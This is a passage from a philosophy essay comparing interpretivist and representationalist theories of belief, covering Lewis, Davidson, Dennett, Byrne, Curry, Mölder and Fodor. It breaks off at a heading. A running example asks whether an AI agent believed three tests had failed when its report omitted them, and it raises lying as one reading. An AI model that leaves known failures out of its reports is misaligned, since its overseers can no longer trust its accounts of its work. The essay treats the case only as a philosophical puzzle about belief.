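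The 1974 paper reads as if we could interpret Karl by himself. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls this unduly individualistic and corrects it with the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of its normal causes and effects. One calculator has a factory defect: it can still get into the state, but the state doesn't have its normal effects. If we looked only at this calculator, we would have no reason to say that the number was in the register. Lewis thinks we would still say so, and be right, because in a 58C being in that state is having that number in the register.

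He says the same about people. Karl believes that he is a fool if he is in a state that the best interpretation of his kind, perhaps human beings, identifies as the belief that one is a fool. This can be true even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not attribute that belief to him. Lewis calls the best scheme for interpreting the whole kind "*ipso facto* correct".

This view rests on a theory called analytic functionalism. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), which defends Lewis, explains it as the view that folk psychology, our everyday theory of persons, defines mental states by their typical causal roles. A belief's role includes its usual causes, such as certain experiences, and its usual effects in combination with desires and other beliefs. To have the belief is to be in whatever inner state typically plays that role in one's population. Belief and desire are defined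 together, since the role of each involves the other. If no state plays a role perfectly, the word for that mental state refers to whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough.

So inner states matter to Lewis in a way they don't to Davidson. In "Reduction of Mind" (1994), which Elliott quotes, Lewis considers the view that someone's beliefs are just those that would make best sense of her behavioural dispositions. He classes it as behaviourism and sides with its critics, calling himself a "robust realist" who takes beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour. The calculator example shows why the difference matters. A completely paralysed man may be in a state that would make anyone else cry out or reach for a glass of water. It would be hard to credit him with pain or thirst on the basis of his own dispositions alone, but Lewis can do so because of what the state does in other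 people.

Lewis admits that it seems odd for what Karl believes now to depend on what causes what in somebody else. But it would also be odd if a mental state could never fail to have its usual effects. He presents his theory as a compromise in which the state itself is in Karl, and only whether it counts as a particular belief depends partly on other people. Exceptions also have to be rare, since a state that usually failed to play the role would no longer be the state that typically plays it.

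In the tribunal's case, investigators might identify the agent's internal state when it wrote its report, and find that other copies of the same system, when in that state, mention three failures if asked and return to those tests if they have time. Lewis's theory would then favour saying that the agent believed three tests had failed, even if a fault had prevented the state from having those effects in this copy. The tribunal would still have to decide which systems are of the agent's kind. Copies of one model are the natural choice, as with calculators, but Lewis accepts that sometimes nothing settles which of several kinds is the right one. If the choice affects which belief someone has, the belief is to that extent indeterminate.

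### Fit and humanity

In his later work, Lewis replaced the 1974 principles of charity and rationalization with a different division, which Elliott puts at the centre of the theory. Principles of fit specify how a state's content has to match its causal role. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A system of beliefs and desires that makes raising it a good means to one's ends should typically cause that intention. In perception, a state that round things usually cause is a good candidate for being the experience of seeing something round, and it should normally lead to the belief that something round is there.

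These principles apply to what Karl would do as well as to what he does. In Lewis's simplified model, we attribute a set of credences and utilities to Karl only if, after taking in any new piece of evidence, he would still act to maximise expected utility according to those utilities and the updated credences. Elliott gives the example of a man who fears clowns. He may never run away from one if the circus never comes to town, but he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, and this disposition is part of what it is to have the fear.

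Many different assignments could satisfy the principles of fit, so Lewis adds principles of humanity, which restrict contents directly. Some rule out beliefs and desires that would be unintelligible in someone who had lived the subject's life, such as Lewis's example of a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Others limit which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence, and count against contents built from contrived, unnatural properties. Elliott holds that humanity mainly breaks ties between assignments that fit equally well.

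The difference between humanity and the charity of 1974 is easy to miss, especially because Lewis changed his terminology more than once. Charity covered both how Karl's beliefs should respond to his evidence and what it would be reasonable for him to think and want. In the later theory, the response to evidence is part of a belief's causal role and so belongs to fit, while humanity covers only the restrictions on what people can intelligibly think and want. Other philosophers distinguish the two differently. For Simon Blackburn, whom Byrne mentions, charity roughly means making the subject's beliefs as true as possible, and humanity means making the subject as intelligible as possible.

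### What Elliott thinks Lewis did not hold

Elliott argues that critics often attack a theory Lewis never held. One misreading is that Lewis was an interpretivist who thought a person's beliefs consist in patterns of behaviour and evidence. Elliott rejects this reading because of the role inner states play in Lewis's theory, whereas Byrne rejects it for a different reason. Elliott allows that Lewis counts as an interpretivist if the word covers any theory on which standards of rationality are part of what makes something a belief, but he sees little point in such a vague label.

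Another misreading treats charity and rationalization as independent. Anandi Hattiangadi pictures them as two voters who rank the possible interpretations of Karl. Ms Charity considers only his evidence and Ms Rationalisation only his behaviour, and the correct interpretation is the best compromise between their rankings. Elliott objects that neither voter considers how Karl would have behaved if his evidence had been different, so a fear of clowns that he never showed would not affect either ranking.

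Elliott also denies that Lewis wanted to interpret people as being as rational as possible. Lewis wrote that folk psychology credits us with only "a modicum of rationality", and that nobody has to be perfectly rational to have beliefs. The expected-utility formula is therefore an idealisation of the real constraint. An interpretation on which Karl has a brilliant hidden reason for every apparent blunder would be worse than one on which he blunders.

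Critics have also tied Lewis to a set of mathematical results called representation theorems. These show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, some combination of credences and utilities would produce exactly those preferences. This suggests that we could find out what a person would choose from each set of options, infer their preferences from those choices, and then calculate their credences and utilities. Elliott replies with the example of Karl, a cyclist riding towards another who is in the wrong lane. Karl would prefer to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other rider go round him, and his last is to stop. For the proposed method to work, Karl would have to carry on if he could not change lanes. But if he discovered that he couldn't, he might well suspect that the other rider couldn't either, and then he would stop. Removing the option would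 change what he believes, so his choice would not reveal the preferences he had before.

This is persuasive as an account of Lewis's work as a whole. Elliott grants that the 1974 paper invites several of these misreadings, and quotes Lewis's later remark that he had conceded too much to Davidson in it. Still, Lewis never gave a full list of the principles of fit or humanity, or said how closely a state must match a role to count as occupying it. Elliott thinks there is no precise answer to give. That may be true of folk psychology, which people use for everyday purposes, but it leaves the theory with least to offer in unusual cases, such as AI agents.

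### Williams: making someone responsive to reasons

Elliott also denies that Lewis needed a separate theory of perception and choice before he could explain belief. J. R. G. Williams, who found it bizarre to make one person's beliefs depend on another's outlook, developed such a theory. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2020) divides representation into layers to explain how it arises in a physical world. The most basic layer consists of perception and intention, through which the world acts on a person and she acts on it. Beliefs and desires come next, and language depends on them.

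Williams explains the basic layer through functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and an experience can have the function of being produced by red, round things. The experience then represents that something red and round is there. Given these contents, interpretation determines the rest. As *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) formulates his view, someone has a basic belief if and only if she is in a repeatable inner state that plays the belief role, and the interpretation that makes her most rational assigns that belief's content to the state. The interpretation has to make rational how she is disposed to act, given what she perceives.

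Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most substantively rational, which requires more than consistency and includes responding well to the reasons their experience gives them. Imagine a man who burns his hand whenever he touches a lit stove, and each time becomes surer that the next touch will be cool. His beliefs may never contradict one another, and he acts in ways that would get him what he wants if they were true, but he ignores the reasons his experience gives him. A consistent interpretation of a sensible cook can therefore be wrong because it describes the cook as someone like this man.

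A person can respond well to reasons and still be wrong. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, discusses a case from the philosopher Imogen Dickie in which Sally sees red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do so. In fact a demon is hitting the balls with a tennis racket at whim. Dickie argues that colour explains nothing in Sally's world, so interpreting her as thinking about redness rather than some contrived property no longer makes her more responsive to reasons. Yet she surely is thinking about redness. Williams answers that Sally has reasoned well from misleading data. Her explanation is good, though false, and a way of forming beliefs can justify them if it is reliable in normal circumstances, even though Sally's circumstances are not normal. The reply is reasonable, but it makes what Sally is thinking about depend on a theory of justification, and philosophers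 disagree about justification at least as much as about belief.

Elliott doubts that a person's perceptions and intentions can be settled before her beliefs. An interpretation could describe an ordinary person as always certain that she can do only one thing, which turns out to be whatever she does. Every act of hers would then be trivially the best available, so rationalization alone can't exclude this interpretation. Lewis's theory can exclude it because it settles what a person sees, believes, wants and thinks she can do all at once, and nobody with normal experience would have reason to be so fatalistic. Williams can't use that reason, because he has to settle a person's options before her beliefs.

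Williams also replies to a difficulty about functions raised by the philosopher Adam Pautz. Suppose particles came together by chance, in a world with no living things, to form an exact duplicate of Sally looking at a tomato. Pautz thinks the duplicate's experience would give her a reason to believe that something red and round was there. Williams denies this, because her states have no history or regular causes that could give them functions. He admits that it takes some effort not to credit her with an experience of something red. His verdict resembles Davidson's on the swamp replica, though Davidson's reason was that the replica had never learned any words.

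Williams concedes more to another of Pautz's objections. His 2020 formulation implies that a believer has a separate inner state for each of her basic beliefs. Pautz imagines Sally, whose brain manipulates sentence-like states of this kind, and a twin who has the same conscious experiences, does the same things and accepts the same sentences, but whose brain works as a connectionist network. In such a network, many simple connected units can together store a single piece of information, and there may be no separate state for each belief. Williams accepts that a twin like this could have beliefs, and that he has to revise his account. But he rejects Pautz's further claim that everyone who matched Sally in these respects would share her beliefs. He says that a creature that merely looked up its responses in an enormous table would be "as dumb as a toaster".

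Lewis had less to revise, because he thought that folk psychology tells us little about how a person's beliefs divide into separate states. He preferred to assign content to the whole system of beliefs and desires. Elliott compares these contents to the numbers on a temperature scale, which we use to keep track of how hot things are without supposing that the things contain numbers. If that is right, failing to find a separate state inside the agent that meant "three tests failed" would not show that the agent had lost track of the failures. The tribunal would still have to ask what the agent's total state typically does.

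## Views on which belief depends on an attributor's judgement

Lewis could have dropped his mighty knower without changing his theory. Other theories can't spare their interpreter, and Byrne sets out to refute them. He attributes to Davidson and Dennett, with some caution, the view that every instance of this formula is true:

> A person *x* believes that *p* if and only if, had there been a suitably informed ideal interpreter, she would have been disposed to attribute to *x* the belief that *p*.

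The formula has to hold a priori, meaning that we could know it just by thinking about the concept of belief. "Suitably informed" also can't just mean informed enough to be right, or the formula would be trivially true.

### Judgement-dependence

Byrne takes the idea behind the formula from Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston, who worked on it separately. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Our best opinion about what those things are may match the extension because we are skilful or lucky. The best chemists may be right about which rings contain gold, but nothing in the concept of gold guarantees that they are. With some other concepts, the match seems to be no accident. It is hard to see how a joke could be funny if nobody with a good sense of humour would ever judge it funny. Johnston calls a concept judgement-dependent if it is a priori that its extension coincides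 with our best opinion about it. Byrne defines interpretivism as the thesis that the concepts of belief and the other propositional attitudes are judgement-dependent.

Byrne argues that his "if and only if" formula doesn't show that the interpreter's judgement makes the person a believer, because such a statement gives neither side priority. We know a priori that a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but it doesn't follow that the angles make the sides equal. The formula also presupposes the interpreter's own beliefs. Later writers often use it to express the claim that interpretation constitutes belief, but Bruno Mölder points out in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation* that Byrne himself did not use it that way.

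The formula would still be useful if it were true. An ideal interpreter would presumably interpret two people differently only if they or their surroundings differed physically. It would follow that two people could differ in their beliefs only if there were such a difference, and we could know this without reducing belief to anything physical.

### Dennett's interpreter and Davidson's

Dennett bases his theory of belief on predicting behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, but can often predict it by treating the machine as an opponent that wants to win and thinks, say, that it should get its queen out early. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. In "True Believers" (1979), which Byrne quotes, he holds that to believe something is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and to which the most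 predictive interpretation attributes that belief. Curry traces this standard to evolution, arguing that natural selection gave people the intentional stance for predicting behaviour, so they ought to interpret each other in whatever way predicts best. An interpretation could be the most predictive one even if nobody had thought of it, so Dennett sounds closer to Lewis than to Byrne's formula. Byrne counts Dennett as an interpretivist because Dennett shows no sign of wanting to eliminate interpreters from the theory.

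Byrne calls Dennett's ideal interpreter the Homely Interpreter. This interpreter uses the same unspoken methods that ordinary people use to decide what someone believes, but she never misapplies them, never tires and can watch her subject on hidden cameras. She has to watch because her everyday methods would not work on a list of the subject's movements, just as an art lover could not judge whether a painting was beautiful from a list of the colours on each part of the canvas. Davidson's radical interpreter, by contrast, can work from written records.

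### Believers who escape observation

The believer whose rays confuse anyone nearby is a problem for the Homely Interpreter. Asking how she would interpret him without the rays does not solve the problem if, by a law of nature, some of his beliefs produce them. Without the rays he would not have those beliefs, so she would be interpreting a man with a different mind.

Other believers might be invisible, or so large that nobody could observe more than a small part of them. We could give the interpreter extraordinary senses to observe them, but she is a believer herself, so if she can have such senses, other believers can too. Byrne imagines a believer who uses such senses to establish, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. As soon as an interpreter began observing him, however discreetly, he would detect her and change his mind, so no Homely Interpreter could discover his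 belief.

One possible repair, modelled on Wright's work, moves the interpreter to the front of the formula: if there were a suitably informed interpreter, then the man would believe something if and only if she would be disposed to attribute it to him. This avoids the problem of the unobserved believer, because the formula now covers only what he would believe while she was interpreting him. But it does not cover people whom nobody is interpreting, and the rays would still mislead her.

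These cases are far-fetched, but Byrne needs only conceivable exceptions, since his opponents claim to know a priori that there are none. The cases count only against the Homely Interpreter.

### The forgotten rabbit again

Both interpreters have trouble with the walker who noticed a rabbit, gave no sign of it and then forgot it. An interpreter who knew only what he did would have to be undecided, which by the formula would make it indeterminate whether he had the belief. Or she might believe his later denial, which would mean that he definitely lacked it. Byrne thinks both results are wrong, because the man did have the belief.

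The formula would still fail if the interpreter could look inside the man's head. Byrne imagines that a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up in his brain. Even if the lit bulb guaranteed that he had the belief, it is not a priori that an interpreter who saw it could tell what he believed. And if someone showed a priori that believing in a rabbit just is having the bulb lit, the account of belief would no longer need an interpreter.

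Byrne raises two objections to the obvious remedy, which is to tell the interpreter what the man would have done, for instance if he had met a rabbit hunter. The first is that we can't describe this hypothetical conduct in terms of what the man would have believed, since there is no reason to tell her about those beliefs while withholding his actual ones. The second is that if we describe it in neutral terms, she has a vast number of facts that she could never have gathered by watching him. No ordinary person or anthropologist is in that position, so arguments that start from how such people interpret each other can't show that this interpreter would always succeed.

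The second of these objections weakens the arguments for interpretivism more than the thesis itself. Davidson's fully informed interpreter knows what would prompt a speaker's assent, which might well include what would have made the walker mention the rabbit. Byrne's case therefore doesn't show that such an interpreter would make a mistake. But Davidson still needs a reason to think that she would never make one, and the practice of interpretation can't supply it.

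### Learning the subject's language

Many beliefs show only in what people say, so an interpreter has to understand her subject's language. Assuming that she already understands it would presuppose facts about what he believes. The Homely Interpreter would therefore have to learn the language, but Byrne sees little hope of proving that an idealised version of himself, moved to China, would be bound to learn Chinese by everyday methods.

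Davidson is better placed, since radical interpretation is a method for learning a language from scratch. But Byrne can't find an argument that the method must always work, so he builds one from Davidson's remark in "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990) that observable behaviour determines meaning. The argument runs roughly as follows. There can be no private languages, so other people must be able to know what a speaker's sentences mean. Our reasons for thinking that we understand a speaker ultimately come from observing speakers' behaviour. Anyone could therefore learn any language by observing someone who speaks it.

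Byrne finds several gaps. If "behaviour" means bodily movements, it is not obvious that we observe only behaviour, since we also seem to see people acting and hear them stating things. If it means statements and actions, the interpreter starts out knowing what she was supposed to discover. Even if others could know what a language means, it doesn't follow that an outsider could learn it. It looks like an empirical fact that human beings can learn each other's languages. An outsider who could learn the language from a talkative speaker might also be unable to learn it from a quiet one, who has beliefs too.

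In a later reply to critics, Davidson wrote that he had never argued that radical interpretation of natural languages must be possible, only that it is. This avoids the objection, but Byrne says it conflicts with Davidson's 1983 essay, which used an all-knowing interpreter to argue against scepticism. Byrne doesn't see how that argument could work if it depended on an empirical premise about human languages.

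Byrne objects only to the guarantee that some interpreter would find out what a person believes. He does not object to the claim that her behavioural dispositions fix what she believes, so someone who accepts all his objections could still hold the best-fit claim.

### What survives

At the end of the paper, Byrne asks whether a weaker formula would do better, one that makes the interpreter's attribution sufficient for belief but not necessary. The interpreter might then miss some of a person's beliefs, but the person would have every belief she attributed. Byrne replies with the example of a man who looks at a cup in good light, says that there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems obviously to believe that there is a cup, but he may suspect that someone is tricking him with an illusion and be playing along to hide his suspicion. To rule this out, the interpreter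 would have to know what he would do in other circumstances, so she faces the same difficulty as with the rabbit.

In a note, Byrne considers a last fallback, the claim that something has beliefs and desires of some kind if a suitably informed interpreter would judge that it does. This is close to Alan Turing's proposal for testing machines, which Byrne states roughly as the claim that anything able to convince a human questioner over a teleprinter that it was thinking would be thinking. He doubts that anyone could find a convincing counterexample to the last formula, but he suspects that it has the same appeal as the bad argument that other minds exist because you are a paradigm case of another mind. Even this would be of limited use to the tribunal, which could conclude that the agent had beliefs, but not that the agent believed three tests had failed.

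### Mölder: attributions that would stand up to revision

Mölder keeps interpretation in his theory but drops the ideal interpreter. According to a review of his 2010 book *Mind Ascribed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a person has a belief if and only if it is "canonically ascribable" to her. An ascription (his word for an attribution) is canonical if it comes close to maximum coherence with the sources of evidence and would not need revising if someone made it. These sources include what the person does, the stimuli that affect her, her background and the other mental states ascribable to her.

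In *Mind Re-ascribed*, Mölder argues against using an ideal interpreter to explain this standard. As Curry explains, ordinary people can't be ideal interpreters, so all their attributions would fall short. Mölder wants a standard that they can meet but can also fail to meet. He therefore denies that attributing a belief to someone is enough to give them that belief, since a person might attribute it on a whim and ignore the evidence. On his view, someone can also have a belief that nobody has attributed to them, because the belief needs only to be ascribable.

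But if nobody has to interpret the person, it is unclear what interpretation adds. Krzysztof Poslajko, who defends a simpler theory, makes this point using boulders. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across. People chose that threshold, but no one thinks that interpretation makes a rock a boulder. Mölder answers that once the meaning of "boulder" is fixed, a measurement settles whether the word applies. An interpreter deciding whether someone believes something has to weigh many kinds of evidence together, in a new way each time, using a skill that nobody could fully write down as rules.

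Mölder is probably right about the skill, but this doesn't show that belief depends on interpretation. Radiologists too may be unable to write down everything they know about reading X-rays, but whether a bone is fractured doesn't depend on how they read the image. Mölder also needs the premise that having a belief is just being correctly describable as having it. He accepts this premise, but someone who thinks beliefs are inner states will not.

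Curry takes Mölder to hold that a community's standards help determine which attributions are canonical, and objects that Mölder doesn't specify which community. The parishioner might count as believing different things by the standards of the parish, the diocese and Western culture. Mölder treats such a conflict as a good reason to seek further revisions. Seeking revisions is sensible when people disagree about the evidence, but it doesn't help the priest and the deacon, who agree about it.

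### Two right answers about one parishioner

Curry thinks the priest and the deacon may have no reason to revise anything. He compares them to a person and a black bear looking at a wild raspberry. If the fruit looks dull red to the person and vivid red to the bear in every light and from every angle, neither is misperceiving it. It has one colour relative to human eyes and another relative to the bear's. The bear's vision may be better for finding raspberries among leaves, but this does not make the human's less accurate. Similarly, the priest's model of belief may be more useful for running a parish without being truer than the deacon's.

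Curry borrows his account of truth from Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to match a stereotype of how people with that belief tend to act, react, think and feel. Curry replaces the shared stereotype with the attributor's own model. The parishioner's model has no special authority. She may know more than the two men about her passing thoughts and feelings, but Curry denies that she has direct access to her beliefs. He treats what she believes relative to her own model as a third fact.

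This matters only if people's models differ, and Curry cites psychological research to suggest that they do. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argue from ethnographic and experimental work that culture strongly affects how people learn to think about beliefs. Curry reports that members of collectivist cultures are less likely than members of individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots, and that people whose languages have few words for mental states seem to use coarser models. Models also differ within cultures. Shannon Spaulding describes deep disagreements between reasonable adults with the same evidence, and mentions the reactions to the case of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. People also tend to use more detailed models for members of their own group, even one as small as those who share a hobby. They attribute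 beliefs for many purposes besides predicting or making sense of behaviour, including to pass judgement on someone or keep them in line.

This research supports the claim that people interpret each other differently, but not the claim that all their interpretations are correct. When someone applies a crude stereotype to a stranger, the natural explanation is that he gets the stranger wrong. To support Curry's relativism, a study would have to find people who agreed about all of a person's dispositions and still disagreed about her beliefs. Curry stipulates that agreement in his parable, but people in real disputes rarely come close to it. He says only that the evidence makes variation in people's models plausible. He also expects conflicts like the one in the parish to be unusual, because teaching, imitation and social pressure push people towards similar models.

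Even in the parable, the disagreement may be partly about words. Curry accepts that the two men could agree on a detailed description of the parishioner's attitude, sceptical but reverent, and differ only over whether to call it belief. He replies that the classification still matters because it affects how each of them would counsel her. That gives them a reason to argue about the classification, but they could do so without supposing that she has two beliefs.

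### Models and verdicts

Poslajko develops a dilemma from Byrne's work. If belief depends on the judgement of an ideal interpreter, the theory loses its connection to how people actually interpret each other. If it depends on the judgement of an ordinary interpreter, nobody can ever be wrong about what someone else believes. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, replies that belief depends on an actual interpreter's model, not on her judgement. In his example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him condemn factory farming, sees him refuse meat several times and concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her model of that belief includes being sincere about it and avoiding meat when alone. George does neither, so her judgement is false by her own model.

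The paper clarifies Curry's relativism more than it changes it, since belief in the parable already depended on the priest's model. But Curry now rejects judgement-dependence outright, and adds that a person can have a belief that nobody ever attributes to her. He still requires that somebody actually has a model of that belief.

In *Folk Psychological Models and the Metaphysics of Belief* (2023), Poslajko accepts that this leaves room for error, but asks why belief should depend on models at all. We may well use models to work out what people believe, even if beliefs are inner states that the models describe imperfectly. Relative truth doesn't imply dependence either. On one theory of time, the truth of a statement about the future depends on when someone assesses it, but that person doesn't create the future.

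A person has countless dispositions to act, think and feel. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) argues that only a model of belief gives us a principled reason to group some of them together as a belief, unless we appeal to an inner state that underlies them. He compares belief to nutrition. He says that a peach in a world without digestive systems would contain the same chemicals but would not be nutritious, and that people without interpreters would similarly have dispositions but no beliefs.

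This is a good reply to anyone who thinks belief is just having the appropriate dispositions but can't say what makes them appropriate. However, the models may not have to exist. We could say that a peach in a world without animals is nutritious because it would nourish an animal that ate it. Likewise, we could use our own model to pick out a pattern of dispositions and say that people would have had that pattern, and so the belief, even if nobody had ever thought about belief. Lewis used our everyday theory of persons in much this way.

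No one discussed here holds that one actual person's verdict settles what another person believes. That view is the second half of Poslajko's dilemma, and they treat it as something to avoid. Curry comes closest, because he lets an actual person's conception of belief set the standard. If the deacon adopted the priest's model, he could truly say that the parishioner believes in the resurrection, although nothing about her had changed. Curry adds that the deacon's earlier denial would remain true by the model he was using at the time.

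Suppose two members of the tribunal have different models of what it takes for an agent to believe that three tests have failed. The first member's model requires only that the agent would have mentioned the failures if asked. The second's also requires that it would have gone back to those tests given another hour. If the agent would have mentioned the failures but not gone back to the tests, then on Curry's view the first member could truly say that it had the belief and the second could truly deny it. If it would have done neither, both would be wrong to say it had the belief.

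## The opposing view: beliefs as inner states to be discovered

The two tribunal members disagreed about which dispositions the agent needed, but both assumed that dispositions were what mattered. Representationalists instead hold that a belief is an inner representation that plays a certain causal role in thought and action. On this view, an interpreter could account for everything a person says and does and still be wrong about her beliefs.

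### Fodor's inner symbols

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor did more than anyone to develop this view. His *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) distinguishes two doctrines. According to the representational theory of mind, propositional attitudes are relations between organisms and mental representations. According to the computational theory, mental processes have access only to the formal properties of those representations, such as their shape and structure, not to what they stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his aim as vindicating the core of folk psychology within a physicalist framework.

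The restriction to formal properties helps to explain how a physical thing could reason. Someone who believes that the bridge is down, and that if the bridge is down the road will be busy, will probably conclude that the road will be busy. Her conclusion makes sense because of what the first two beliefs mean, but it is hard to see how a meaning could cause anything to happen in a brain. Suppose, though, that her beliefs are sentence-like symbols. A mechanism that responded only to their form, as a computer does, could write down "Q" whenever it found "P" together with "if P then Q". It would never derive a falsehood from truths, even though it had no access to what "P" meant.

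If thoughts have parts, we can also explain why people who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally think that the mouse sees the tiger. A woman may believe that her neighbour is honest but doubt that the person who wrote an anonymous letter is, even though her neighbour wrote it. A representationalist can say that she has two representations of the same man and hasn't connected them.

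Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, add an argument from experimental psychology. They call their theory psychofunctionalist because they rely on cognitive science to discover what causal role makes a representation a belief, whereas Lewis took the role from everyday platitudes. Their main opponents are dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel, who identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. They also criticize interpretivists, who in their view likewise treat belief as a matter of surface features.

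### The experiments

In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people had to pick cards out of a deck. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of people's beliefs about the task. Someone with the negative instruction who sees a spade has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can act. A dispositionalist could reply that believing the negative instruction partly consists in being disposed to sort slowly, but that would not explain where the disposition comes from.

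Reverberi and colleagues (2012) tested for unconscious inference by showing people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashing a 3 too briefly for them to notice. They then responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3, although one might expect a mere association between the numbers to work in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the result as evidence that the mind draws such conclusions automatically, from the form of its representations.

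They rely most heavily on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, participants turned knobs a quarter-turn at a time, a task designed to be dull. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell people who were waiting to take part that it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they had liked the task more than those who got $20 did. If rewards simply strengthened attitudes, the $20 group would have given the higher ratings. On the dissonance account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the participants paid $1 had evidence that they had behaved badly for no good reason. They escaped the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which would mean they hadn't lied.

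In another common design, someone ranks a dozen albums, chooses between two that she ranked next to each other, and later ranks them all again. The album she chose tends to go up and the one she rejected tends to go down. People with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories show this shift too, which suggests it doesn't depend on remembering the choice and deliberately justifying it. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single ranking is a rough measure of what someone likes. She is more likely to choose an album that her first ranking placed too low, and that album would tend to rise the second time even if she never changed her mind.

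These experiments count against anyone who thinks that beliefs are always obvious to a sensible observer, or that people revise them only for good reasons. It is less clear that they count against Davidson or Lewis. The psychologists inferred what people believed from ratings, rankings and response times, and a fully informed interpreter could use the same data. She could interpret the badly paid participants as having talked themselves into a convenient belief, much as Davidson interprets self-deception. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that a theory of what belief is should follow the best explanation of how beliefs work, and that this explanation involves representations. An interpretivist can accept that representations help explain how beliefs work and still deny that beliefs are representations.

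### Stored but not retrieved

Schwitzgebel describes a man who reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, but later drives towards it as usual and remembers the email only when he is nearly there. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear answer to whether the man believed, as he set out, that the bridge was closed, because he had some of the relevant dispositions and lacked others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think he had stored the belief and failed to retrieve it. In their view, people keep beliefs in separate stores, and beliefs in different stores may contradict each other. Lewis described contradictory beliefs of his own: that a street ran north to south, that a railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

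This suggests a third reading of the agent's conduct, beyond the tribunal's two. The agent may have had an internal record of the three failures when it wrote its report, but not used it. If so, it neither lied nor lost the information. We would say that the driver knew the bridge was closed and that it had slipped his mind, and a representationalist could say the same of the agent.

Schwitzgebel also asks whether, if we believe that there are eight planets, we also believe that there are fewer than nine, or fewer than 127. The list is endless, and it seems unlikely that each item has its own representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an empirical question. On their view, some of these propositions are stored and people infer the rest when they need them, which should normally take longer. They admit that speed is only a rough guide, since recalling an old password can be slower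 than working out something new. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel replies that representationalists commit themselves to far more about the mind's architecture than anyone knows, and mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. He also doubts that they can specify which representations do the causal work. The objection is fair, but it may show only that representationalists have more to find out.

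### Causes come before interpretations

The woman boarded up her windows because she believed that a hurricane might be coming. If the belief caused her to do this, she had it before she picked up the hammer. The onlooker formed his opinion only after he saw her hammering, so his opinion can't have given her the belief.

This refutes the view that attributing a belief creates it, but Davidson, Lewis and Curry do not hold that view. On the best-fit claim, her dispositions were already in place, and so was her belief. A harder question is whether a belief that consists in dispositions could have made her do anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that fragility alone does not break a glass, because something has to hit it. In the same way, they argue, a disposition to board up windows leads to no hammering until a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, triggers it.

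A dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Representationalists reply that the best candidate is a representation, since nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to each belief. A dispositionalist who agrees has accepted representationalism. She would also find it hard to deny that beliefs cause anything, because in inference two beliefs cause a third.

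Dennett answers that beliefs are patterns, and that patterns can explain things. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* notes that he takes the patterns interpreters recognise to be real. A traffic jam might be a useful comparison. It is a pattern in the positions and speeds of many cars, and no one could find it by taking one car apart, yet it makes people late and exists before anyone reports it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that dispositions can explain in this looser sense, as when the fragility of glass helps us understand why nobody builds cars out of it. But they want to know the steps inside a person by which a belief leads to an act, and identifying a pattern does not explain this. An interpretivist can agree that these steps are worth knowing and leave them to psychologists.

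Davidson answered differently in "Mental Events" (1970). He held that mental events cause physical ones and that, whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both. But he thought no strict laws connect beliefs with physical events, because, as Ellis explains, correct attributions of belief have to respect norms of rationality. If all this is right, a mental event that causes a movement must fall under a physical law, and so must be a physical event. On this view, when the woman came to expect a hurricane, that was an event in her body, probably in her brain. It happened when it did, with the effects it had, whether or not anyone interpreted her.

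This deals with the timing, and Davidson doesn't need a standard kind of brain state for each belief, because he identifies only individual mental events with individual physical ones. But the belief's content may still play no part in causing the action. Suppose a parcel containing a contract falls off a shelf and breaks a vase. The vase breaks because the parcel is heavy, and the contract's terms make no difference. Likewise, the event in the woman's brain might have caused the hammering through its electrical properties, whether or not it was about a hurricane. Davidson thought it was confused to ask whether the content mattered, since events cause each other however we describe them. Many philosophers still want to know whether she would have picked up the hammer if the event had been about something else.

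Fodor has a version of the same problem. If mental processes respond only to a symbol's form, its meaning doesn't affect them either. He replied that a science can have laws at one level and mechanisms at another. For example, it is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, though the mechanism is genetic. Similarly, there can be laws about what people with certain beliefs do, while the underlying mechanisms respond only to form. This reply is sensible, but an interpretivist can use it too, so causal explanation gives representationalists less of an advantage than they claim.

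### Block's machine

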